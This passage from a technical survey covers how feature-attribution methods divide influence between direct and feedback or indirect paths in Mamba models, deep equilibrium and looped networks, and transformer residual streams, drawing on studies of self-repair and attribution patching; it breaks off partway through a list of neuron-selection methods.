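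MambaLRP gave its highest score to the first frame in 67 per cent of 300 clips from one dataset, compared with 28 per cent for READ and about 6 per cent by chance. VideoMamba's classifier uses the state at the end of a backward scan, which finishes with the first frame, so that frame's content has had the least time to fade. Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for the first frame as a bias, and READ partly corrects for it by dividing by how much any content at a given position could contribute. Some of the preference may be accurate, though, if the model retains more from the first frame.

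### Counting selection with a reference

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) assigns relevance to the parameters as well as the content, an approach that MambaLRP left open. The preprint, not yet peer reviewed, adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier. MambaLIFT explains the difference between an image's class score and that of a reference image, so biases cancel out. VMamba scans each image in four directions, along rows and columns, and MambaLIFT keeps the relevance from each direction separate until the routes merge.

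For a product y = a · b, where a⁰ and b⁰ are the reference values and Δ marks a change from them, the rule is

R_a = b⁰ · Δa + ½ · Δa · Δb

and likewise for b. Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the interaction. When VMamba writes to the state, it multiplies three input-dependent factors: the step size, B and the content. MambaLIFT then divides each pairwise interaction equally between two factors and the three-way interaction equally among all three. It treats Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ as a product of two factors, so the relevance that travels back through the state is weighted by the average of the actual and reference values of A.

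In the two-token example, this rule assigns 2 to the first token, 1 to the second token's content and −0.5 to its selection, as IG does. The −0.5 is the sum of a gain of 0.5 from opening the gate to new content and a loss of 1 from clearing the old state.

Kakati and Puhan tested two sizes of VMamba on 1,000 photographs that they had not used to choose settings. When they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller model and 3.81 on the larger, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP. When they used blurred pixels instead, the advantage shrank, and they claim only that MambaLIFT is no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent to it on the larger.

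Even the first comparison doesn't show that counting selection improves the ranking. MambaLIFT's main results use the average of four random-noise references. With a plain average-colour reference, it reached at most 3.83 on the images reserved for choosing settings, while MambaLRP reached 3.85. MambaLIFT counted selection with both kinds of reference, so its lead seems to depend on the noise references. Losing the selection route may matter less for ranking pixels than the two-token example suggests.

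### Relevance through memory and the effect of removing it

MambaLIFT's separate accounts matter more for feedback than its rankings do. For each block, they split the selective layer's relevance into the share read out at the step where it enters and the share read out later, after passing through the fed-back state at least once. In the smaller model, the later share rises from 0.21 in the first block to about 0.6 in the last few. Content has positive relevance in all 14 blocks, while selection has negative relevance in nine, as it did for the second token above.

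Kakati and Puhan then tested these attributions by intervention. At every step, they replaced the previous state with its value for the reference image, so that no difference could pass through the recurrence. With the noise references, MambaLIFT had attributed 30 per cent of the score difference to memory. If that attribution was accurate, blocking memory should have lowered the score by about that amount. Instead, the score rose by 29 per cent of the difference. Across images, the correlation between the attributed share and the measured effect was 0.44.

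The two-token example has the same discrepancy. The second token receives a relevance of 0.5, but its presence lowers the output by 0.5. The two differ because the attribution splits the effect of the interaction between the tokens, while the intervention assigns all of it to the removed token. In Kakati and Puhan's tests, relevance and intervention effects agreed to within 0.14 per cent for very small changes, so the disagreement comes from interactions in large changes.

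Several other choices change how relevance is split without changing the total. Weighting the fed-back state by the reference value of A, rather than by the average of the reference and actual values, still conserves relevance, but the maps then had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the originals. The choice of reference matters even more. Maps from black and average-colour references had a correlation of 0.11, and the share attributed to memory ranged from 10 to 56 per cent across three kinds of reference.

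MambaLIFT is also slow. On the smaller model, it takes about 2.2 seconds per image with one reference and 3.2 with a batch of four, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP. The VMamba versions in these tests have a state of size 1 and no output gate, so the experiments don't show how the method would handle the larger states and gated blocks of Mamba language models, or whether counting selection matters more for text.

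## Networks that loop until they settle

An LSTM or a Mamba layer goes round its loop once for each token, so the length of the text fixes the number of steps. Other networks go round without reading anything new. They apply one block of layers to its own output again and again, which gives them the depth of a large network with the weights of a small one. A looped transformer does this for a limited number of loops. A deep equilibrium model, which *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) introduced, instead outputs the state that another pass through the block would leave unchanged:

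z* = f(z*, x)

Here f is the block, x is the input and z* is the settled state, known as a fixed point or equilibrium. The model can find z* without looping, by starting from z = 0 and solving the equation with a root-finding algorithm such as Newton's method. There may then be no chain of steps to unroll, so the derivative has to come from the equation itself.

### The derivative at a fixed point

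Suppose x changes slightly. The equilibrium moves because f depends on x directly, and also because f depends on the equilibrium:

dz*/dx = ∂f/∂x + J · dz*/dx

J is the derivative of f with respect to z, a matrix with one entry for each pair of units. Moving the J term to the left gives (I − J) · dz*/dx = ∂f/∂x, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x

This is implicit differentiation. It uses only values at the equilibrium, so it works regardless of how the solver reached it, as Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) point out in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*.

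The inverse, which comes up again with attribution graphs and generated text, expands into a series much as 1/(1 − a) does for ordinary numbers:

dz*/dx = ∂f/∂x + J · ∂f/∂x + J² · ∂f/∂x + …

The first term is the direct effect, and each later term covers one more trip round the loop.

If the one-unit loop from earlier runs indefinitely, it settles at the solution of z = 0.5z + x, which is 4 for x = 2. The slope of z with respect to x is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, of which 1 comes from the direct path and 1 from feedback. Gradient × input is therefore 4, and half of it is direct. In any one-unit loop with strength a and input weight 1, the total slope is 1/(1 − a) and the feedback share is a.

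The trips around the loop are paths of influence, and they don't have to match the steps the computer took. For example, Newton's method solves this linear equation in one step, but half of the slope still comes from feedback.

### Loops close to strength 1

| Loop strength | Total slope | Direct | Feedback | Terms needed to come within 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.33 | 7 |
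| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 459 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | (the series diverges) |

The series converges if J's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Near strength 1, the total becomes very large and sensitive to small changes in strength. Raising the strength from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the slope from 100 to 200, so a small error in J can ruin an attribution.

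The inverse has a weaker requirement, that no eigenvalue equals 1. At strength 2, the equation z = 2z + x has the solution z = −x, so raising the input lowers the equilibrium. Repeated looping moves away from this solution, but a root-finder can still reach it, as Bai and colleagues illustrate for slopes above 1. Subtracting the direct slope of 1 from the total slope of −1 still gives a feedback part of −2, but this is no longer a sum over trips, which all have positive slopes.

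Bai and colleagues report that equilibrium models need more solver iterations as training goes on, sometimes over three times as many by the end, while the entries of J grow. Programmers usually cap the number of iterations, so the solver may stop before it reaches the fixed point and produce noisy gradients. Bai and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising large values in J during training. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes gradients through ordinary equilibrium models as approximate and proposes a variant with exact gradients.

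Approximate gradients may also cause problems outside training. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that researchers had used them to search for small input changes that fool equilibrium models, which raised concerns that the models had weaknesses these gradients didn't reveal. An attribution based on the same gradients could miss the same sensitivities.

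### Keeping only the first term

Solving for the inverse in every backward pass takes a lot of computation, so some training methods skip it. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) present Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop*. In these models, a transformer produces an initial estimate of the output, and a smaller block refines the estimate until it settles. Their one-step approximation replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I, which keeps only the first term of the series.

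In a language model with 60 million parameters, this approximation made little difference to training. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.05 with the approximation and 33.91 with the full inverse, which needed 4.8 times as much memory and took 2.7 times as long per step. But the approximation is not always good enough. The settings for the largest Attractor Model, with 770 million parameters, list a full backward solve. For Sudoku and maze puzzles, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used a more accurate approximation because the one-step version could be too crude. They cite a small recursive network whose accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4 to 56.5 per cent when its developer switched to a one-step approximation.

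None of this work concerns attribution, but the series implies that input scores computed with the one-step rule include only the direct part of the slope. They omit the feedback share, which is half of the slope at strength 0.5 and nine tenths at 0.9. Training can tolerate such errors as long as each update still lowers the loss, but in attribution the size of the score is the result.

The omission can also reverse a sign. Take two units, with the second as the output:

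z₁ = x
z₂ = 0.3x − 0.5z₁

The direct slope of z₂ is 0.3 and one trip around the loop adds −0.5, for a total of −0.2. The one-step rule therefore gives x a positive score, although raising x lowers the output. This loop is stable and settles after two steps, and its strength is not close to 1.

The one-step gradient approximation is useful for attribution if the full gradient is also available. It detaches z* where it re-enters the block, so subtracting it from the full gradient leaves the part due to feedback.

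Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also found that the transformer's first guess moves so close to the equilibrium during training that removing the refinement loop afterwards reduces accuracy only slightly. Feedback can still account for half of the slope in such a model. Suppose the refinement step is z = 0.5z + 0.5g, where g is both the first guess and the starting state. The equilibrium is g, so deleting the loop leaves the output unchanged, but the slope with respect to g is 0.5 direct and 0.5 feedback. Deleting the loop therefore tests whether the model needs it, not how influence divides between the direct and feedback paths.

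### IG and LRP at an equilibrium

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no test of IG or LRP on equilibrium models or looped transformers, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Both methods work on the settled linear loop, as they did on the three-step version, and each gives x a score of 4.

In practice, though, LRP's stabiliser could absorb much of the total when feedback is strong. With ε = 0.1, it absorbs about 5 per cent in this loop. If the strength is 0.99 and the input is 0.04, almost all of the influence is feedback. The state also settles at 4, but the stabiliser absorbs 71 per cent of the total.

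IG has to find a new equilibrium at each point on its line, and the equilibrium may jump. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) warns that the solution can depend on the solver's starting point, which implies that there may be more than one. For example, repeatedly applying z = tanh(2z + x) from z = 0 leaves the state at 0 when x = 0, but for any positive x, however small, the state climbs to at least 0.957. At x = 1 it reaches 0.995. No slope on the line captures the jump, so IG from x = 0 to x = 1 gives x a score of about 0.04 although the output rose by 0.995, which violates completeness.

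### A layer that runs in every loop

Looped language models typically repeat a block of several layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four such models on 256 school arithmetic problems and compared each layer's state with its value after 128 loops. Three settled quickly: Huginn-0125, Parcae, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to a looped design. Each of their layers had its own fixed point, so the state followed the same closed circuit in every loop. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

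Each layer also had much the same role in every loop. In most of the models, the pattern of roles within a loop resembled that of a whole ordinary transformer. Attention mixed information across tokens more in some layers than in others, the states in the middle were the most useful for answering multiple-choice questions, and next-token predictions improved towards the end. In Ouro, which has no separate output layers after the loop, the early layers of later loops partly undid the previous loop's prediction before building it up again.

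Blayney and colleagues ran no attribution experiments, so the following points about a shared layer are inferences. If a model settles, one description of what a layer does can cover all of its later loops. A single score for the layer's contribution is harder to interpret, because the same operation affects the output less the earlier it happens. In the one-unit loop, identical inputs contributed 2, 1 and 0.5.

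This also matters for activation patching. In a settled loop of strength 0.5 with an input of 2, setting the input to zero at a single step, with ten loops left, changes the output by only about 0.002. Setting it to zero at every step reduces the output from 4 to 0. Patching an essential layer in only one early loop could therefore make it look irrelevant. It is safer to score each run of the layer separately and add up the scores. In a model like Ouro, the layer's function may also change if it runs for more loops than it did in training.

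Blayney and colleagues report spectral radii of 0.24 to 0.52 for four trained models. These values describe only a linear map that carries the state between loops. They leave out whatever the attention and other nonlinear layers pass on, so they aren't feedback shares. Even this linear analysis doesn't strictly apply to Huginn-0125, because the model rescales its state at every layer.

Whether a loop settles depends partly on how the input enters. In randomly initialised models, Blayney and colleagues found that most designs settled when the input was supplied again in every loop, and none were stable without it. An Attractor Model that received its first guess only as a starting state had a perplexity of 51.92 instead of 34.05, and only 12.4 per cent of tokens converged. As in the one-unit loop, the influence of the starting state fades with each trip. If the loop settles at a single fixed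 point, an input that entered only at the start eventually has no effect on the result, so the derivative with respect to that input is zero.

### Influence by loop, for training examples

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, do split attribution scores by loop, but they attribute a model's behaviour to training examples, not to parts of its input. Their starting point is TracIn, an existing method that estimates how much training on an example z lowered the loss on another example z′:

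TracIn(z, z′) = Σ over saved checkpoints of (learning rate) × ∇loss(z) · ∇loss(z′)

The gradients here are with respect to the model's weights, which a looped model reuses in every loop. The gradient for z′ is therefore a sum with one term per loop. Replacing the whole gradient with the term for one loop gives the training example's influence on that loop of the computation for z′. Kaissis and colleagues call this Step-Decomposed Influence. The scores for all loops add up exactly to the TracIn score, and they can show opposite effects in early and late loops that cancel in the total.

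In one experiment, a looped transformer learned to compute whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. On an alternating string, the influence scores rose and fell with a period of four loops. This led the researchers to examine the hidden state, which cycled through four clusters. A simple lookup table based on those clusters was about 93 per cent accurate on strings of length 40. In a Sudoku model, influence lasted into later loops for harder puzzles, which also gained the most from extra loops.

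The third experiment used Nanochat, a chat model with 328 million parameters. On arithmetic problems, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the total influence, and influence fell roughly geometrically with each earlier loop, regardless of how many loops the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its loops, since it appears to distinguish the last few. A settled loop of strength 0.5 could explain the pattern more simply, because its last step always accounts for half of the slope and each earlier step for half as much as the next, without any counter. Their observation that accuracy stops improving after four loops fits a settled loop equally well.

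Training truncated Nanochat's backward pass to four loops, which makes the influence of earlier loops exactly zero, so Kaissis and colleagues recomputed the scores with a full backward pass. The one-step approximation is an extreme case of this truncation. An input's gradient can also be split by loop, as in the one-unit loop, but their experiments did not cover this.

### Predictive-coding feedback in image networks

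Feedback in the brain's visual system runs from higher areas to lower ones and within each area. In the theory of predictive coding, higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, and prediction errors drive further updates. *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics* (Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues, ESANN 2025) examines VGG16, an image classifier, with such feedback connections added. At each time step, a layer's new activity is a weighted mix of the signal from below, the prediction from above and its own previous value, with a correction for prediction error. At step 0, the network is purely feedforward.

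The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which multiplies the feature maps of a late layer by weights based on the gradient of a class score and adds up the results. They used the last convolutional layer and the correct class. They scored each heatmap by its overlap with a hand-checked outline of the object, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

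On 2,000 images, the average overlap was about 0.30 at step 0. It rose to at most about 0.31 over the next few steps, then declined. Choksi and colleagues suggest that they may not have found the best settings or that the network hadn't converged. With heavy noise added to the images, the heatmaps recovered more clearly over time, especially when the signals from below and above both had large weights. With little noise, the updates didn't help much.

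Heatmaps score well on this measure when they cover the object, but the classifier may not rely on the object. If the network recognised a boat by the water around it, an accurate heatmap would score badly. The noisy-image result is still interesting because Choksi and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback also helped such networks classify noisy images.

The study compares whole heatmaps at different steps but does not divide each one into direct and feedback parts. Separating them would be difficult with Grad-CAM here. Its gradient covers only the path from the last convolutional layer to the class score, so feedback to earlier layers affects the heatmap mainly by changing the activations. A more direct test would extend the gradient back to the image through the unrolled steps, then repeat the calculation with the top-down predictions detached.

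If such a network settles, the inverse formula might apply instead. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, prove that a predictive-coding network whose last hidden layer feeds into its first has the same equilibrium as a corresponding deep equilibrium model, and that its training rule approximates the implicit gradient. Their network has a different architecture from the modified VGG16, though. If the VGG16 network hadn't settled, an exact split would require unrolling the steps it took.

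## Residual connections: when direct and later-layer effects cancel

Later layers of a transformer can subtract much of what an earlier layer added to the residual stream. The feedback in the one-unit loop with a negative weight did the same, although residual connections form no loop within one forward pass. A single score for the earlier layer combines its direct effect with the opposing effect through later layers, so the score can be small even when both effects are large.

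### Credit at an addition

At each position in the text, the residual stream starts as a vector for the token there. Each attention layer adds a vector to it, and so does each MLP layer, which applies a small feedforward network to every position separately. After the last layer L, the stream is

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the token's vector and the a's and m's are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. The model divides r by a normalisation factor that measures its overall size, then multiplies the result by one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

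In a single addition, y = x + g, the derivative of y with respect to each term is 1, so a backward pass passes the full gradient at y to both x and g. LRP divides the relevance of y in proportion to the two terms, so x receives x/(x + g) of it. This is the epsilon rule with both weights equal to 1. If x = 10, g = −9 and y is the output, both gradient × input and LRP assign 10 to x and −9 to g.

The methods differ when g(x) = −0.09x². At x = 10, g is −9 and the output y = x + g(x) is 1. The slope of g there is −1.8, so gradient × input assigns −18 to the route through g and −8 to x overall. An LRP rule that conserves relevance passes back exactly the −9 that g received, so x scores 1. This score matches y, but the separate contributions of 10 and −9 are visible only at the addition.

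### Reading off the direct effect

With the normalisation factor frozen at its actual value, each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of r, so it splits into one term per component. That term is the component's direct effect on the logit. Suppose a component writes 2 in the direction of the token "Spain", everything else in the stream adds up to 10 in that direction, and the normalisation factor is 4. The logit for "Spain" is then 12/4 = 3, and the component's direct effect is 2/4 = 0.5.

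McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that replacing the component's output, while holding the outputs of all other layers at their actual values, changes the logit by the negative of this term. This assumes that the replacement has no direct effect on the logit. The term is therefore a natural direct effect in Pearl's sense, and detaching the outputs of all later layers gives the same number.

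One forward pass gives every component's direct effect on the next-token prediction, but for most components this effect is zero. Only attention moves information between positions, so a component at an earlier position can affect the prediction only through a later attention layer.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. To measure a layer's total effect, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large if later layers depend on the replaced output.

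Two responses in later layers explain the gap. First, another attention layer could compensate. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it. These responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

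McGrath and colleagues illustrate erasure and backup with a component that outputs x, normally equal to u, and a later component that adds f, so that y = x + f. With erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0. With a backup, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u when x is set to 0, so the output is u either way. In both cases, x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero.

A gradient can show erasure, because f has a slope of −1 that cancels the direct slope of 1. But it can miss a backup that switches on only when x falls below half its normal value. The backup's slope is 0 at the normal value, so x gets full credit even though removing it changes nothing. Erasure is also present in the unmodified run, while a backup appears only when someone intervenes.

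Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured these responses for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Their definition is

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is the total effect of the replacement minus its direct effect, so it is the change that reaches the logit through later components or the normalisation factor.

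On a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in the language model Pythia-1B had a total effect smaller than their direct effect. This was true even in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can change in response to a head's removal. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. In the "Spain" example, suppose that removing the component lowers the normalisation factor from 4 to 3.9. The logit then falls to 10/3.9 ≈ 2.56 instead of 2.5, so a 2.5 per cent change in the factor offsets 13 per cent of the component's direct effect.

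Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging, which turned every negative value into zero.

Much of the remaining self-repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that erased less after the intervention. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10 per cent of the direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases, though the neuron differed between prompts. Self-repair also varied too much between tokens for a single percentage to describe a head. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head raised the logit. Rushing and Nanda warn that some of this may be a side effect of putting the model into states that no real input would produce.

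### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Replacing an activation with its value from another input, as in these experiments, is activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use pairs of prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They run the model on the first prompt, the clean one, but give one component n the activation it has on the second. The component's effect is the resulting change in the loss ℒ, which measures how unlikely the model considers the correct answer "Spain":

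I(n) = ℒ(clean prompt, with n set to its value on the other prompt) − ℒ(clean prompt)

Testing each component requires its own forward pass. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from one gradient. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, the estimate is

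Î(n) = (n on the other prompt − n on the clean prompt) · ∂ℒ/∂n

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda calculated that scoring every head at every position this way would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching.

Nanda's original version patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, while the version above, which patches in the other direction, tests whether it is necessary. A head may be sufficient but not necessary if it has a good backup.

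Attribution patching is gradient × input with the difference in activations between two prompts in place of the input. The gradient includes every path through the later layers, so the score estimates the total effect rather than the direct effect. The method uses the slope at a single point, so it works best for small changes. Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for whole residual streams.

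### When cancellation hides a component

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is. An underestimate of 10 per cent would give 1.9. If the indirect effect were +9, the same errors would change the total of 19 by only 0.9.

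Kramár and colleagues worried more about missed components than false alarms, because a researcher can check the highest-scoring components with activation patching but will never look at the ones near the bottom of the list. Their improved method, AtP*, addresses two causes of such misses.

The first addition, GradDrop, deals with cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to detaching that output. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of the L estimates, divided by L − 1 because the pass that drops the component's own layer always gives zero.

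Suppose the component is in layer 3 of a 36-layer model and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 20. Dropping layer 20 gives an estimate of 10, dropping layer 3 gives 0, and each of the other 34 passes gives 0.1. The GradDrop score is (10 + 3.4)/35 = 0.38, nearly four times the original estimate of 0.1. In a 12-layer model, a component with the same effects would score 1.0. GradDrop therefore helps rank components but does not estimate the size of their effects.

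Kramár and colleagues explain GradDrop using the sum over routes. Each route from a component is defined by the set of later layers it passes through, and the direct route passes through none. With three later layers, there are eight routes. Dropping one layer removes the four routes that pass through it, and dropping all three would leave only the direct effect. GradDrop drops only one layer at a time, so it disturbs the cancellation without isolating the direct effect.

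The other addition, the query-key fix, applies to attention, where a softmax turns the match between a query and each key into a weight. When one key already has almost all the weight, the softmax is nearly flat. For example, if the first of two keys leads by 6 before the softmax, its weight is 0.998. If a patch puts it 2 behind, its weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.02. The query-key fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. How weight moves among several keys inside the softmax is a further problem for attribution.

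On the city prompts, Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated rank of each component in Pythia-12B with its true rank. The query-key fix accounted for most of the improvement in attention, and GradDrop recovered three badly underrated MLP neurons. To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by that of its total effect. Two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. Their indirect effects must have opposed their direct effects and been at least 4.35 and 11.2 times as large as the total, so errors in the indirect part would have strongly affected the estimate.

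The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between indirect routes. Two neurons on one pair of prompts show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because whether two effects cancel depends on the prompt. They recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the query-key fix for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

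All these comparisons use activation patching as the standard, and activation patching gives the example component an effect of 1. That is the right number for predicting what would happen without the component, but it doesn't show how much the component contributed directly to the answer, which is 10.

### Scoring edges

Scoring each connection, or edge, separately avoids some of the cancellation. Every later layer reads the same sum, so a component's contribution to a layer's input is its own output. Edge attribution patching therefore multiplies the change in the component's output by the gradient at the input of the layer that reads it. In the example, the edge straight to the output scores 10 and the edge into layer 20 scores −9.9. These add up to the component's old score of 0.1, but now the two effects are shown separately. The score for the edge into layer 20 still includes everything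 that later layers do with that layer's output, so it doesn't isolate one complete route.

Two variants replace the single gradient in this formula. The first, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which helps when the gradient at one point is misleading. EAP-IG moves the whole input from one prompt to the other, so all components change together and the same set of gradients can be used for every edge. Activation patching changes only one component, so the two methods can give different results when components interact.

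Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the coefficients from an LRP backward pass. At a tanh, as in the LSTM, this replaces the slope (0.01 at an input of 3) with the ratio of output to input (0.33). The table shows the drop in output predicted with the slope and with the ratio when a component supplies that input of 3 and a patch lowers it.

| Value on the other prompt | True fall | Slope predicts | Ratio predicts |
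|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.332 |

The ratio is exact if the patch sets the value to zero, but can be much too large for a smaller change. LRP for transformers also detaches the normalisation factor, so it leaves out the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation.

A test on image classifiers suggests that changing the backward pass in this general way can help substantially. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces edges between features in the residual stream, where a feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained network learned to detect. It uses the strongest edges to choose a small circuit, then measures how much of the model's score for the class remains when only that circuit is active. With ordinary gradients, an average of 74.2 per cent of the score remained for a standard vision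 transformer and 52.2 per cent for the image model CLIP. With a method that removes and rescales some of the backward routes, the averages rose to 94.1 and 82.3 per cent.

These figures are for whole circuits, so they don't show whether any single edge has the right score. A circuit can reproduce the output well even if the attribution wrongly divides its effect between direct and indirect paths.

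### Correcting for the response of later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error in attribution patching comes from. If δ is the change in the activation and M is the output score, the true effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so the second term measures how the slope changes along the patch. Since M depends on the activation through the rest of the network, H includes the curvature of every later layer.

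Suppose, for example, that the cancelling component has a direct effect of 10t and an indirect effect of −9.9t + 0.9t², where t runs from 0 for no patch to 1 for the full patch. The total effect is 0.1t + 0.9t², which is 1 at the full patch. The slope at t = 0 gives an estimate of 0.1, which omits the 0.9 from the second-order term. All the curvature here is in the indirect route. The same would be true of a head's output in a real transformer if M were a logit and the normalisation factor stayed fixed, because the direct route would then be linear.

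For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than leaving it uncorrected. This is good evidence that the response of later layers causes most of the error. Zhang and Wang also class AtP* as a method that uses only local information. That is fair for the query-key fix but not for GradDrop, which changes the backward pass through later layers.

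Their correction computes δᵀHδ with a second backward pass through the first. For large changes, it can divide the patch into several steps and correct the estimate at each step. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". In the fact task, Zhang and Wang replaced one token of the prompt with a random one.

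| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | IG, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

Unlike EAP-IG, IG in this table moves one head at a time from its old value to its new one. It would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model.

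The paper claims that a one-step correction lowers this error by 72 to 90 per cent for attention heads, but its results for 14 combinations of model and task don't support this. The error fell by 4 to 62 per cent in twelve combinations and by 92 per cent in one, and it more than doubled for Pythia-410M on the name task. Five steps did better than one wherever Zhang and Wang tried them.

The result on the fact task is harder to explain. Averaging the gradient along the patch gives the exact effect if the sampled points are close enough together, by the same argument that gives IG its completeness. But on Gemma-2-2B, IG and the five-step correction both leave an error of about 41 per cent. Curvature that a few more steps would capture probably isn't the whole reason. The output may change abruptly between the sampled points, or the patch may differ from the change that the formulas describe.

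Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. The cancelling component scores 0.9/0.1 = 9, far above their threshold of 0.3 for flagging components in Pythia-410M. In that model, the threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such an error. The score did identify a head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. After correction, the head ranked 12th.

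I'm less convinced by the proposal to flag unreliable components and then correct them. Calculating the reliability score already requires the second-order term, so flagging saves work only if the correction takes several steps. Each component also needs its own extra backward pass, while activation patching gives its exact effect in one forward pass. Once a component looks doubtful, patching it seems simpler. The analysis is more useful as an explanation of why gradients fail, though it doesn't divide the corrected total among routes.

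### A repair that acts on the direct route

An estimate of the total effect can also be unsuitable for a particular task. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired language models that kept writing code for outdated versions of software libraries. Each repair changed the vectors that a chosen set of MLP neurons adds to the residual stream. They calculated the changes from the direct route alone, treating the later layers as fixed, and then repeated the calculation up to ten times to account for how those layers responded.

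They compared three ways of choosing the neurons, with the same number of neurons and the same formula for the changes:

- Input × gradient multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss.
- The contrastive gradient multiplies the activation by the gradient of the difference between two logits, one for the correct token and one for the token that the model prefers.
- The direct score, which the paper calls contrastive semantics, measures how much the neuron adds to the same difference without going through any later layer.

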